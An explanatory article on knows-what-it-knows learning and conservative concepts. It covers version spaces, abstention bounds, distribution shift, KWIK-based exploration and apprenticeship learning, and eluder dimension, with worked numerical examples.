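# Knows-what-it-knows learning and conservative concept boundaries

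## What examples leave undecided, and why it matters when a machine optimizes

Knows-what-it-knows (KWIK) learning is a framework in machine learning theory for programs that answer only when their evidence determines the answer, and otherwise ask. Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced it in 2008. A conservative concept, a related idea from AI safety research, is a learned category, such as "screwdriver" or "sandwich", that stays close to the examples people have approved, so that a machine asked to make one produces something ordinary. Both ideas respond to the fact that any finite set of examples fits many different rules, which classify unlabelled cases differently.

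### The examples and the rules that fit them

In the basic setting, a person gives a program inputs with their correct labels, and the program returns a rule for labelling new inputs. It chooses that rule from a set of candidates called its *hypothesis class*. Suppose each input is a whole number from 1 to 1,024, giving the thickness of a shelf in some fine unit, and the label "yes" means that the shelf bears its load. The correct rule labels every number from some threshold upward "yes" and every number below it "no". The program is given this much but not the threshold, which may be any of the 1,024 numbers, so its hypothesis class contains 1,024 rules.

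The learner now receives three labels: "no" for 300, "yes" for 800, and "no" for 500. Each label eliminates candidates. The "no" for 300 rules out every threshold up to and including 300, and the "yes" for 800 rules out every threshold above 800. The rules that agree with every label so far make up the *version space*.

| Labels so far | Surviving thresholds | Rules left | Inputs still open |
|---|---|---|---|
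| none | 1 to 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 300 "no" | 301 to 1,024 | 724 | 723 |
| 800 "yes" | 301 to 800 | 500 | 499 |
| 500 "no" | 501 to 800 | 300 | 299 |

All 300 remaining rules output "no" on the numbers from 1 to 500 and "yes" on those from 800 to 1,024, so three labels have determined the output for 725 inputs. The rules disagree on the 299 numbers from 501 to 799.

When all 300 surviving rules agree on a number, their answer must be right, provided that the labels are correct and the true rule is one of the 1,024, an assumption known as *realizability*. A correct label never eliminates the true rule, so the true rule is still among the 300 and gives the same answer as the rest. A large majority offers no such guarantee. On 510, for instance, 290 of the rules output "no" and 10 output "yes". But a threshold of 505 fits the three labels exactly as well as a threshold of 700 does, and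 the count of 290 to 10 gives a probability only if there are grounds to think all thresholds equally likely. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015), a survey of the field, sketches the general argument that if a learner answers where the surviving rules disagree, at least one of them contradicts the answer and could be the true rule.

So a learner that must never be wrong has to decline to answer on 501 to 799. This is called *abstention*, written ⊥ in the formal literature. Balsubramani compares it to a general practitioner referring a puzzling patient to a specialist. The referral takes time and money, but a wrong diagnosis may be much worse. *Coverage* is the share of cases on which a learner does answer. If all 1,024 numbers are equally likely, coverage in the shelf example is 725 out of 1,024, or about 71 percent. For thresholds, the learner only has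 to store the highest known "no" and the lowest known "yes", because these two numbers describe the whole version space. Balsubramani points out that for richer classes, an explicit list of the surviving rules can take an exponential amount of memory.

### Where the assumptions give way

The deduction depends on realizability, the assumption that the true rule is among those the learner considers. Suppose that very thick shelves pull their brackets out of the wall, so that the true rule outputs "yes" from 600 to 1,000 and "no" above that. The learner receives the same three labels and is left with the same 300 rules, all of which output "yes" on 1,010, so it wrongly answers "yes". Because the remaining rules agree about thick shelves, the learner never asks for a label there, and the mistake can persist. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk from the Machine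 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, treats this as one of the main problems with KWIK learning, because a program's hypotheses have to fit inside the program and the actual universe is too large to fit.

A different assumption, the *i.i.d. assumption* (for "independent and identically distributed"), is that training cases and later cases are all drawn independently from one fixed distribution. This makes the training sample a fair guide to later cases. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it is used on.

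The effect of a shift in inputs depends on whether the learner can abstain. A learner that always answers might use the threshold 650, about halfway along the range the examples leave undecided, when the true threshold is 700. It is then wrong on the 50 numbers from 650 to 699, or about 5 percent of inputs if all are equally common. If later inputs all come from the numbers 640 to 709, it is wrong on 50 of those 70. A learner that answers only when every threshold consistent with the examples gives the same answer goes from answering 71 percent of inputs to answering none, but makes no errors before or after the shift.

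In the MIRI research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) retell an old parable about a US Army neural network that learned to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. It did suspiciously well because every picture of a Soviet tank came from a sunny day and every picture of an American tank from a cloudy one, and the network had learned brightness. "Tank type" and "brightness" both fitted the training data, and only a Soviet tank under cloud or an American tank in sunshine could have distinguished the two concepts. The agenda also describes a less legendary case from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had a classifier that identified bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. It was using the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day of preparation.

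Sometimes the system itself causes the shift. Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets disguising their tanks once they learn of the classifier, and note that spammers already rewrite their messages in response to spam filters. Guarantees that rest on the i.i.d. assumption then no longer hold. Much of the theory of learners that request labels assumes either i.i.d. data or a very simple hypothesis class, and Taylor and colleagues consider both assumptions far too strong for general use.

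### When the machine chooses the input

An optimizer can find a classifier's mistakes from inside the same system without anyone meaning harm, unlike a spammer, who looks for a filter's mistakes from outside. The optimizer generates candidates and keeps the one that scores highest, so the learned rule helps determine which case occurs instead of only labeling cases that arise independently.

If a machine builds the cheapest shelf that the learner's threshold of 650 allows, it will build one of thickness 650, because thin shelves are cheap. The true threshold is 700, so the shelf falls. The rule is wrong on only 5 percent of all inputs, but the machine fails on every run. The damage comes from accepting shelves that are too thin; with a learned threshold of 750, the machine would build a sound shelf slightly thicker than necessary. A machine that may build only what all 300 remaining rules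 accept would choose 800 and waste 100 units of wood. Taylor and colleagues suggest that one could define a conservative concept in this way, as the set of unambiguously positive instances.

The shelf has one dimension, but real objects have many, and an objective usually covers only a few of them. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, he added, the solution may be highly undesirable. He likened this to the story of King Midas. Taylor and colleagues quote the remark and give the example of a system that learns "screwdriver" from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. It might then produce extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are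 cheaper and easier to make.

Russell qualifies his claim with "often". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that the claim is not obviously true. It probably holds when the system maximizes or minimizes some of the k variables, driving them to values that would not arise naturally. A system that only has to bring those variables to plausible values might behave differently, although the post, as its title indicates, also counts minimizing variance as dangerous optimization. The tiny screwdriver fits the dangerous pattern because pushing cost down also reduces size. The system has no reason to push a variable to extremes when it doesn't affect the score, such as the colour of the handle when all paints cost the same.

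An *edge case* is an instance that satisfies a learned concept but lacks what its designers wanted. The tiny screwdriver is one, and the toxic sandwich in MIRI's talk is another. Ordinary training gives weak protection against edge cases. A classifier needs negative examples that resemble the negatives it will meet in use. Taylor and colleagues observe that once a system maximizes the classifier's score, the relevant negatives are the edge cases, which the training set often represents badly. Few people would think to include a two-millimetre screwdriver as a negative example. A search can also find errors very close to inputs that the classifier labels correctly. MIRI cites an experiment by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy in which a classifier correctly labelled a picture as a panda with 57 percent confidence, then labelled it a gibbon with 99 percent confidence after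 they made a tiny, deliberately chosen change to it.

### Early work on declining to answer

C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition and his later *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) treat refusal as an extra option with its own loss. The rule, restated in Hellman and Raviv's *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970), is to reject an observation when the probability w of its most likely class is below a threshold t, which is set by the losses for errors and rejections. An answer is wrong with probability 1 − w, so if an error has a loss of 10 and a rejection a loss of 1, answering has an expected loss of 10(1 − w), and rejecting is better whenever w is below 0.9. This rule minimizes expected loss, provided the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a later paper, shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated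 probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for separate classes.

Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, used sets of rules instead of probabilities. His algorithm maintains a representation of every rule consistent with the training data and eliminates those that conflict with each new instance. He discusses its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. The algorithm is guaranteed to find all the consistent rules, but this doesn't establish how often they will agree on a new case. Rivest and Sloan (1988) addressed that question in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*. They call a learner reliable if the program it produces outputs "yes" only on positive instances and "no" only on negative ones. A learner whose program always outputs "I don't know" would be reliable, so they also require usefulness: with probability at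 least 1 − δ, the program must have less than an ε chance of outputting "I don't know" on a case drawn from the same fixed, unknown distribution as the training examples. Their learner meets both requirements if a teacher breaks the concept into simple subconcepts and teaches one per lesson. For the tax concept "dependent", for example, it could decline to classify an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died.

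Methods of this kind can be compared by what they assume about the hypothesis class and the source of the inputs, what they guarantee, and how often they abstain or ask questions. A guarantee may hold on average over some distribution, as Chow's does, or for every answer the learner gives. An average guarantee offers little protection when a search can land on the exception each time. Taylor and colleagues therefore want guarantees that a system will make no significant mistakes after a certain period. How often a method abstains or asks depends heavily on which cases come up. In the shelf example, labeling 650 would cut the 300 remaining rules to 150 whatever the answer, while labeling 501 could leave 299.

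## The KWIK learner: no wrong answers and a limited number of questions

The abstaining learner in the shelf example makes no errors as long as its assumptions hold, but nothing limits how often such a learner may abstain. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) therefore defined a kind of learning that strictly limits both errors and abstentions. A longer journal version followed in 2011, with Alexander Strehl as a fourth author.

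### The protocol

A run of KWIK learning is a series of exchanges between a learner and an environment, which supplies the inputs. Both start with the same hypothesis class H and the same two numbers, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The environment picks the true rule h* from H, and the learner does not see which rule it is. Each exchange then goes as follows:

1. The environment picks an input x and shows it to the learner.
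2. The learner outputs either a prediction or ⊥.
3. A prediction must lie within ε of the correct output, h*(x). One prediction that is further off makes the entire run a failure.
4. After ⊥, the learner sees an observation of the correct output. This may be the exact value, the value plus random noise, or, if the output is a probability, a single 1 or 0 that comes up with that probability.

The environment may be adversarial, choosing the rule and every input to make learning as hard as possible. An algorithm succeeds if the probability of a failed run is at most δ and the number of abstentions in a run never exceeds a limit, B(ε, δ). Ideally, B grows only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe the hypothesis class.

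With δ = 0.05, at least 95 percent of runs must contain no inaccurate answers, however long they are. It does not mean that 5 percent of the answers in each run can be wrong. The limit on abstentions applies even when the true rule lies outside H, but the accuracy requirement does not. A learner with the wrong hypothesis class is therefore allowed no more abstentions than one with the right class, and may go on to give wrong answers.

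### How it differs from older models

KWIK learning combines features of two earlier models. In the *probably approximately correct* (PAC) model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner receives labelled inputs from a fixed distribution and then has to label new ones from the same distribution accurately, without further help. In the *mistake-bound* model, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1987, an adversary may choose the inputs. The learner has to answer every time, sees the correct label when it is wrong, and may make only a limited number of mistakes. An adversary may also choose a KWIK learner's inputs, but the learner may answer "I don't know" a limited number of times and may not make any mistakes.

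A KWIK learner for yes-or-no labels becomes a mistake-bound learner with the same limit if it guesses whenever it would have abstained. Converting in the other direction can require exponentially many abstentions. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) places the two models at opposite ends of a range, and between them it places learners that may make a few mistakes. Li and colleagues also compare KWIK with selective sampling, in which an algorithm requests labels with a changing probability. Such algorithms limit the expected number of mistakes, which is too weak a guarantee for KWIK.

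KWIK learning does not need i.i.d. inputs. The environment may repeat inputs, present them in a misleading order, or choose each one in response to what the learner has just done. Balsubramani points out that the framework therefore covers programs whose own choices determine which data they see next, such as a robot that only learns about the rooms it enters. Some KWIK algorithms do assume that the noise in different observations is independent, but this assumption restricts only the labels.

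A KWIK learner asks only about cases that actually come up. In active learning, by contrast, a program selects the cases for people to label, and *reliable prediction*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warns that the program may end up asking about weird cases that teach it little.

### A navigation problem

Li and colleagues motivate the definition with a small graph in which an agent repeatedly travels from a start to a goal by one of three paths. Each edge has a vector of three numbers that the agent can see. The cost of crossing an edge is the dot product of its vector and a fixed weight vector, w = [1, 2, 0], that the agent cannot see. For example, an edge with the vector [0, 1, 1] has a cost of 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2. The agent observes the cost of every edge it crosses, and its task is to minimize the number of trips on which it takes a path other than the lowest-cost one.

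Every path includes four edges with the vector [1, 1, 1], which cost 3 each. The paths differ in their remaining edges:

| Path | Remaining edges | True cost | Cost if w were [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1] twice | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 |

Li and colleagues give the cost of the bottom path as 15 in one place and 14 in another, but the vectors add up to 14.

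On its first trip the agent takes the middle path, because it has the fewest edges. It observes that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. An ordinary regression program would look for weights that fit these data, and the weights [1, 1, 1] fit them perfectly. With those weights, the other two paths each have an estimated cost of 14, so the agent takes the middle path again. The second trip produces the same data, so the estimate stays the same and the agent keeps taking the middle path, at a cost of 13 per trip.

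The data fix the first weight at 1 and the sum of the other two at 2, so any vector of the form [1, 2 − t, t] fits them and gives the top path a cost of 12 + 2t. The regression program returned t = 1, although nothing in the data supports that value over the others. The true value of t is 0, and the top path has the lowest cost whenever t is below one half.

A KWIK learner works out which costs the data determine. The vector [0, 1, 1] equals [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], so its cost must be 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are. The bottom path therefore costs 14, and the agent can rule it out without taking it. But no combination of the two observed vectors gives [0, 0, 1], so the learner outputs ⊥ for that edge. The agent provisionally assumes the unknown edges cost 0, so the top path looks cheapest, and it tries that path on the second trip. It finds that [0, 0, 1] does cost 0. It now has three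 independent vectors, enough to calculate all the weights, and it keeps to the 12-cost path from then on.

If costs are never negative, this method takes few suboptimal paths in any such graph. Suppose the agent always takes the path that would be cheapest if all unknown edges were free. If it already knows every cost on that path, no other path can be cheaper, because the others cost at least as much even when their unknown edges are counted as free. If the path contains an unknown edge, the agent learns the cost of a vector that is linearly independent of all the earlier ones. This can happen at most d times when the vectors have d numbers, so the agent takes a suboptimal path at most d times.

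### Algorithms and their limits

The simplest KWIK algorithm is memorization. It abstains on each new input, stores the label, and repeats that label whenever the input returns. It abstains at most |X| times, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. It assumes nothing about the rule except that labels are noise-free, but it cannot generalize from one input to another.

The shelf example uses the enumeration algorithm. The algorithm abstains only when the remaining rules disagree, so each label it receives eliminates at least one rule, and it abstains at most |H| − 1 times. With 1,024 possible shelf thresholds, that limit is 1,023. An adversary can force all 1,023 abstentions by setting the true threshold at 1,024 and presenting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, because each "no" then eliminates only one threshold. A learner that could choose its own inputs would need only 10 labels, since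 it could halve the number of candidates each time.

Enumeration can still abstain far less often than memorization. Li and colleagues imagine a bar with n regular patrons. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who these two are. With 20 patrons there are more than a million possible groups to memorize, but only 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so enumeration abstains at most 379 times. (Li and colleagues give the slightly looser limit n(n − 1).) A single evening can eliminate many pairs. If a fight breaks out when eight patrons are there, the instigator is one of those eight and the peacemaker is one of the twelve who stayed away, which leaves 96 pairs. The algorithm can then predict peace on any night when none of the eight comes in.

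A label that contradicted all the remaining rules would prove that the true rule was never in the algorithm's class. This cannot happen with yes-or-no labels, because the algorithm receives labels only where the remaining rules disagree. Some of those rules output "yes" and others "no", so either label is consistent with at least one of them. The shelf learner therefore never learns that very thick shelves fall down.

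KWIK learning can also work with infinitely many hypotheses. Suppose the inputs are points in a plane and the correct output is the distance from the input to some hidden point. The first label places the hidden point on a circle around the first input. The second label gives another circle, which generally crosses the first at two points. The label for a third input, not in line with the first two, determines which of these points is the hidden one, so three abstentions are enough. After two abstentions, the algorithm can already answer for any input on the line through the first two inputs, because both candidates are equally far from every point on that line.

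Noisy labels make learning slower. Take a biased coin whose probability of heads, p, is the correct output. Each abstention shows the learner one toss and never p itself. The coin-learning algorithm abstains T times and from then on outputs the share of heads it saw. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that this share misses p by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Tε²). To bring this down to δ, the algorithm needs

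T = (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 50 × 3.69, or 185 abstentions after rounding up. Tightening the accuracy to ε = 0.01 raises the number a hundredfold, to about 18,400. Lowering the failure probability to δ = 0.005 instead raises it only from 185 to 300.

Noise has a larger effect on linear functions such as the edge costs. A KWIK learner abstains at most d times on a noise-free linear function of d variables, but with noise the limit rises to roughly d³/ε⁴, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so halving ε multiplies it by 16. Strehl and Littman's 2008 algorithm for the noisy case estimates the weights by least squares. It answers only if it has seen enough samples near the current input and those samples are suitable for estimating the output there. Li and colleagues left open whether a general method could convert any noise-free KWIK algorithm into one that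 tolerates noise.

### Combining learners

KWIK learners can also be combined into larger ones. The union algorithm applies when the true rule belongs to one of k hypothesis classes, but which one is unknown. It runs a separate learner for each class and answers only if all of them agree. Otherwise it abstains, passes the correct label to the learners that abstained, and removes any learner whose prediction was wrong. Every abstention uses up part of some learner's own limit or removes a learner, and the learner for the correct class is never removed. The total number of abstentions is therefore at most the sum of the k separate limits plus k − 1. Li and colleagues display a formula that subtracts k − 1, but their proof shows that it should be added.

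In one of their examples, the output is either the distance from x to a hidden point on a number line or a linear function of x. Suppose the union algorithm abstains on the inputs 2 and 8 and receives the labels 2 and 4. The only hidden point that fits is 4, and the only line that fits has slope 1/3 and intercept 4/3. On the input 1, the distance learner outputs 3 and the line learner outputs 5/3. Each output is the only one its learner's hypothesis class allows, but the two differ, so the union algorithm abstains again. The label is 3, which rules out the line learner, and the algorithm answers every later input correctly.

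With noisy labels, one poor prediction is not enough to remove a learner because the observation may be misleading, so the noisy version compares the learners' squared errors over many cases where they disagreed. *reliable prediction* describes a similar method for predicting people's answers to questions, using 100 experts of whom at least one is good. When the experts with good records so far give predictions within ε of one another, the learner outputs one of those predictions. Otherwise, it asks the person and uses the reply to score the experts.

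Another construction gives each part of the input space its own learner. This is useful for a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model of an agent acting in an uncertain environment. An MDP consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 such probabilities, and a separate coin learner can estimate each one. Keeping the overall failure probability at 0.05 means allowing each learner only 0.05/400. At ε = 0.1, this raises the number of observations per learner from 185 to 485.

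### Using ignorance to explore

Li and colleagues originally developed the framework for efficient exploration in *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. They wanted to isolate what made certain reinforcement learning algorithms provably efficient. A leading example is Rmax, which Brafman and Tennenholtz presented in *R-max* (2002).

Rmax maintains a model of the environment in which every state-action pair starts out marked as unknown. The model assumes that each unknown pair gives the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state where that reward continues forever. The agent computes the best plan under this model and follows it. When it has tried a pair often enough, it marks the pair as known, replaces the assumptions with the reward and transition frequencies it has observed, and makes a new plan.

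Because unknown pairs look so attractive, the agent tends to head for them. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that such a plan either earns a nearly optimal reward in the real environment or has a good chance of reaching an unknown pair, just as each trip in the navigation graph is either optimal or informative. The agent has only a limited number of pairs to learn, so with high probability it achieves a nearly optimal average reward after a polynomial number of steps. The proof assumes that the agent always recognizes which state it is in and knows the maximum possible reward in advance.

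The guarantee offers little protection against irreversible mistakes. Brafman and Tennenholtz judge a policy by the reward it can secure from the worst starting state, because an agent without prior knowledge cannot tell that a certain first move leads somewhere terrible. They consider their results interesting mainly for environments where the agent can get from any state to any other. If some states are inescapable, an agent that tries every unknown action within reach may enter one, and the theorem would still hold.

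KWIK learning extends this approach beyond tables of states and actions. Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues explain in *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes* (2010) that an agent can explore efficiently whenever its environment's rewards and transitions are KWIK-learnable. The planner only has to replace each ⊥ with an optimistic value.

The definition of KWIK does not require that optimism, however. The learner outputs ⊥, and the rest of the system determines what happens next. In the navigation graph, a planner that assumes unknown edges have zero cost discovers the 12-cost path. A planner that assigns them a very high cost stays on the 13-cost path forever, as the agent with the guessed weights did. A planner could also ask a person what the edge costs before setting out. The same signal can therefore lead to exploration or caution, and agents that defer to a mentor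 for safety rely on the cautious use.

### Learning from a teacher

Sometimes exploration takes too long to be practical. Walsh and colleagues give the example of a combination lock that opens at only one setting. A lock with 20 two-way switches has more than a million settings, and each failed attempt rules out only one. A teacher who opens the lock once reveals the combination.

In Walsh and colleagues' protocol, the agent acts for one episode, and the teacher may then demonstrate a better way from the same starting point. The agent sees the teacher's actions and rewards, so it can eventually do better than the teacher. It may also use mistake-bound learners, which can guess. If only some of a lock's n switches matter, the learner predicts failure unless every switch position common to all past successes is in place. Each success that it failed to predict shows that at least one of those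 positions was irrelevant, so it needs at most n demonstrations. An agent relying only on these pessimistic guesses would hardly explore, but the teacher supplies the successes it would have missed.

Walsh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi that had to pick up and deliver a passenger on a five-by-five grid. With four to seven demonstrations per trial, it reached optimal behaviour sooner than DOORmax, a KWIK-based agent that explored alone. They also built a version with a Lego robot, which had to learn the effects of its actions. When they told the robot how the walls would affect it, it had 6 conditions to learn about and needed 5 demonstrations and 159 steps. When it also had to learn about the walls, it had 60 conditions and needed 10 demonstrations and 516 steps.

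The drawback of pessimistic guessing is that the teacher ends up demonstrating things the agent could have found out alone. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison combine the two approaches in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*. For matters that the agent can explore efficiently, its learners output ⊥ and the planner fills in the maximum reward. For matters like the lock, the learners guess, often pessimistically. Before each episode the agent reports how much reward it expects, and the teacher steps in only if this is clearly less than the teacher's own policy would earn. An agent that expects too much gets no demonstration, because its own results will correct it.

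They tried this on a simulated task of stacking blocks, where the agent had to learn both when an action was possible and how often it worked. A pure KWIK agent always expected a high reward, so it never received a demonstration and spent its time testing possible preconditions. The combined agent generally learned the preconditions from one demonstration and worked out the success rates for itself. In another simulation, the teacher hunted a monster expertly but ignored berries that were also worth points. The pure KWIK agent explored with little success, and an agent that relied only on guesses and demonstrations learned to hunt but rarely discovered the berries. The combined agent learned to hunt from the teacher and found the berries by exploring, so it outperformed the teacher's policy.

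It is reasonable to let an overconfident agent learn from its failures in a simulation, but less so when a failure could injure someone. Nagarajan and Ravindran, in *KWIK Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, want the agent to avoid dangerous actions that an expert could have prevented, so they send each ⊥ to the expert. Their agent does not observe rewards and has to infer them from the expert's preferences. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

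In each state, the agent goes through the available actions and keeps the best one so far. A KWIK classifier compares this candidate with the next action, and if it outputs ⊥, the agent asks the expert which is better. The classifier may err only when the two actions are almost equally good. With five actions and a permitted loss of 0.1, for example, there are four comparisons, and each may add at most 0.025 to the loss. If the classifier doesn't output ⊥ in any of the four, the chosen action is therefore within 0.1 of the best.

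This relaxes the original rule against mistakes, because the classifier may make any number of small errors near the boundary between "better" and "worse". Nagarajan and Ravindran argue that locating the boundary exactly might take exponentially many questions. For inputs that vary along a single dimension, they give an algorithm that divides the range into 2/ε segments and asks repeatedly within each one, much as the coin learner does. It needs on the order of (1/ε³) ln(2/(εδ)) questions, even if the expert sometimes answers wrongly. Most practical tasks would require classifiers for more than one dimension, and they leave the design of suitable ones to future work.

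## How the KWIK guarantee fares with many hypotheses or a missing truth

KWIK learning works for coins, small tables and linear functions. *reliable prediction* warns that KWIK-learnability is hard to show for anything more complicated than a small finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors. Part of the difficulty is that the rule against mistakes can force the learner to answer "I don't know" a very large number of times, even for a simple class. The accuracy guarantee also assumes realizability, so it does not hold when the true rule lies outside the hypothesis class.

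### What it costs never to guess

An adversary who presents the shelf thicknesses in ascending order and labels each one "no" forces 1,023 abstentions. A learner that may guess can instead take a majority vote among the surviving rules. Each wrong answer then eliminates at least half of them, and ten halvings reduce 1,024 rules to one, so this learner makes at most 10 mistakes on any sequence of inputs.

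On the adversary's sequence, majority vote makes at most one mistake. At the number 1, only the threshold of 1 gives "yes" and the other 1,023 thresholds give "no", so the majority is right. It is also right at every later number until 1,023, where the last two thresholds tie and a mistake is possible.

The gap is wider for conjunctions, which are rules that output "yes" only if all their conditions hold. Li and colleagues note that a guessing learner can learn any conjunction of n yes-or-no variables with n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need to abstain at least a constant multiple of 2^(n/2) times.

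Suppose a permit office recognizes 20 kinds of document and approves an application only if it includes every document on a secret list. The guessing learner can use the same method as the combination-lock learner. It predicts refusal unless the application contains every document that all the previously approved applications shared.

An adversary can make a KWIK learner abstain many times at the same office. The adversary sorts the documents into ten pairs, such as a passport and an identity card, and sends only applicants who bring exactly one document from each pair. There are 2^10 = 1,024 such applications. The secret list could be exactly the ten documents in any one of them, and the office would then approve that application and refuse the other 1,023. Even after 500 refusals, the learner cannot tell whether the next new combination is the right one, so it abstains again. The adversary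 can force at least 1,023 abstentions this way. With 40 documents, the number exceeds one million, while the guessing learner makes at most 41 mistakes.

### Allowing a few mistakes

In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) worked out how many abstentions a learner avoids if it may make k mistakes. When one mistake is allowed, the learner counts how many surviving rules give each answer. It gives the majority answer if fewer than √|H| rules disagree, and otherwise it abstains.

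For 1,024 rules the cutoff is 32. Each abstention then eliminates at least 32 rules, so the learner can abstain at most 32 times before its first mistake. A mistake leaves fewer than 32 rules, which ordinary enumeration can then narrow down, for a total of at most 64 abstentions. In general, if k mistakes are allowed, the limit is (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions.

| Mistakes allowed | Limit on abstentions with 1,024 rules |
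|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 |

Sayedi and colleagues connect this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with a single egg has to try every floor in turn from the bottom, much as the KWIK learner goes through the shelves. A second egg makes it safe to skip floors. The best strategy for two eggs and n floors takes about √(2n) drops. A learner that keeps adjusting its cutoff in a similar way needs only about 45 abstentions, where the simpler method might need 64.

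Counting the surviving rules takes exponential time for many classes, so Sayedi and colleagues also give fast algorithms for two of them. One learns rules that output "yes" when at least one of certain variables is present. Suppose a patient reacts to some of 20 ingredients. If a meal has exactly one untested ingredient and no known allergen, the learner abstains and finds out whether that ingredient causes a reaction. If it has two or more untested ingredients, the learner predicts a reaction. Each wrong prediction shows that at least two untested ingredients are safe, so a learner that makes M mistakes abstains at most 20 − 2M times. All the mistakes are false alarms, which suits a case where a missed reaction would be worse. The other algorithm learns rules that separate points with a flat boundary, if no point lies too close to it. It estimates the vote from a random sample of the surviving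 boundaries.

These limits hold for whole families of classes and may be loose for a particular one. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, define the best possible limit for each class. They represent the adversary's strategy as a tree that gives the label to reveal and the next input to present for each reply the learner might make. For a learner limited to k mistakes, the extended Littlestone dimension is the largest number of rounds in which the adversary can force a mistake or an abstention.

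For each input, the algorithm calculates the worst-case number of ⊥ ("I don't know") replies that could result from answering "yes", "no" or ⊥, then gives the answer with the smallest number. No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer ⊥ replies. With four thresholds, an adversary can force three if the learner may make no mistakes and two if it may make one. With 1,024 thresholds and one permitted mistake, the adversary can force 44.

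However, the adversary chooses when a permitted mistake happens. At the permit office, a learner that always predicts refusal is wrong about only one of the 1,024 applications, but that is the only one the office would have approved. If a single error could be disastrous, allowing a few errors reduces the number of questions but gives up the protection that KWIK was meant to provide.

### How long a class can surprise a learner

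Li and colleagues left open whether some "dimension" of a hypothesis class could determine its KWIK limit. In the noise-free case, the eluder dimension does. Russo and Van Roy introduced it to analyse programs that choose among actions with unknown payoffs, and Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, study a version for yes-or-no rules. For a given true rule, consider the longest sequence of inputs x₁, …, xₘ such that, for each xᵢ, some rule in the class agrees with the true rule on all the earlier inputs but disagrees with it on xᵢ. The eluder dimension is the largest such m over all choices of true rule.

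A learner that must never err has to abstain on every input in such a sequence, because surviving rules disagree there. Conversely, the inputs on which enumeration abstains form such a sequence. For noise-free yes-or-no labels, the eluder dimension is therefore the smallest number of abstentions that an error-free learner can guarantee. A set of n + 1 thresholds has eluder dimension n, which gives the familiar 1,023 for 1,024 thresholds. *Sign-Rank, Index, and List Replicability* (2026) gives an equivalent measure, up to an additive constant: the length of the longest chain of partial rules in which each extends the one before.

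The shelves and the permit office have high eluder dimensions for different reasons. At the permit office, each application has a possible rule that approves it and refuses all the others, so the adversary can present the applications in any order. The *star number* measures this kind of difficulty. Thresholds have a star number of only 2, but they form a long ordered chain, and an adversary can keep the learner uncertain by moving along it step by step. The *threshold dimension* measures the length of such chains. Li, Foster and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension is finite exactly when both the star number and the threshold dimension are finite. The eluder dimension is at least the larger of the two, and at most exponential in that number.

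A large class can have a small eluder dimension. For example, a rule for 20 switches might output "yes" when an odd number of the switches in a particular subset are on. Each subset gives a different rule, so there are more than a million rules. But a KWIK learner abstains at most 20 times, because it can use the linear algebra from the navigation problem with odd and even in place of ordinary numbers. If a new pattern of switches is a combination of earlier patterns, their labels determine its label.

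Neural networks do much worse. A standard building block is the ReLU unit, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Li, Foster and colleagues proved that even single ReLU units have an eluder dimension exponential in the number of inputs. Dong and colleagues proved the same independently.

This happens because high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. In 8,000 dimensions, for example, one can choose about 485 million vectors of length 1 such that the dot product of any two lies between −0.1 and 0.1. For each vector, there is a ReLU unit that takes the dot product of its input with that vector and subtracts 0.1, so it outputs 0.9 on that vector and zero on all the others. A KWIK learner that has seen only zeros still cannot rule out an output of 0.9 on the next vector, so an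 adversary can make it abstain hundreds of millions of times. For a noise-free linear function of the same inputs, a KWIK learner needs to abstain at most 8,000 times.

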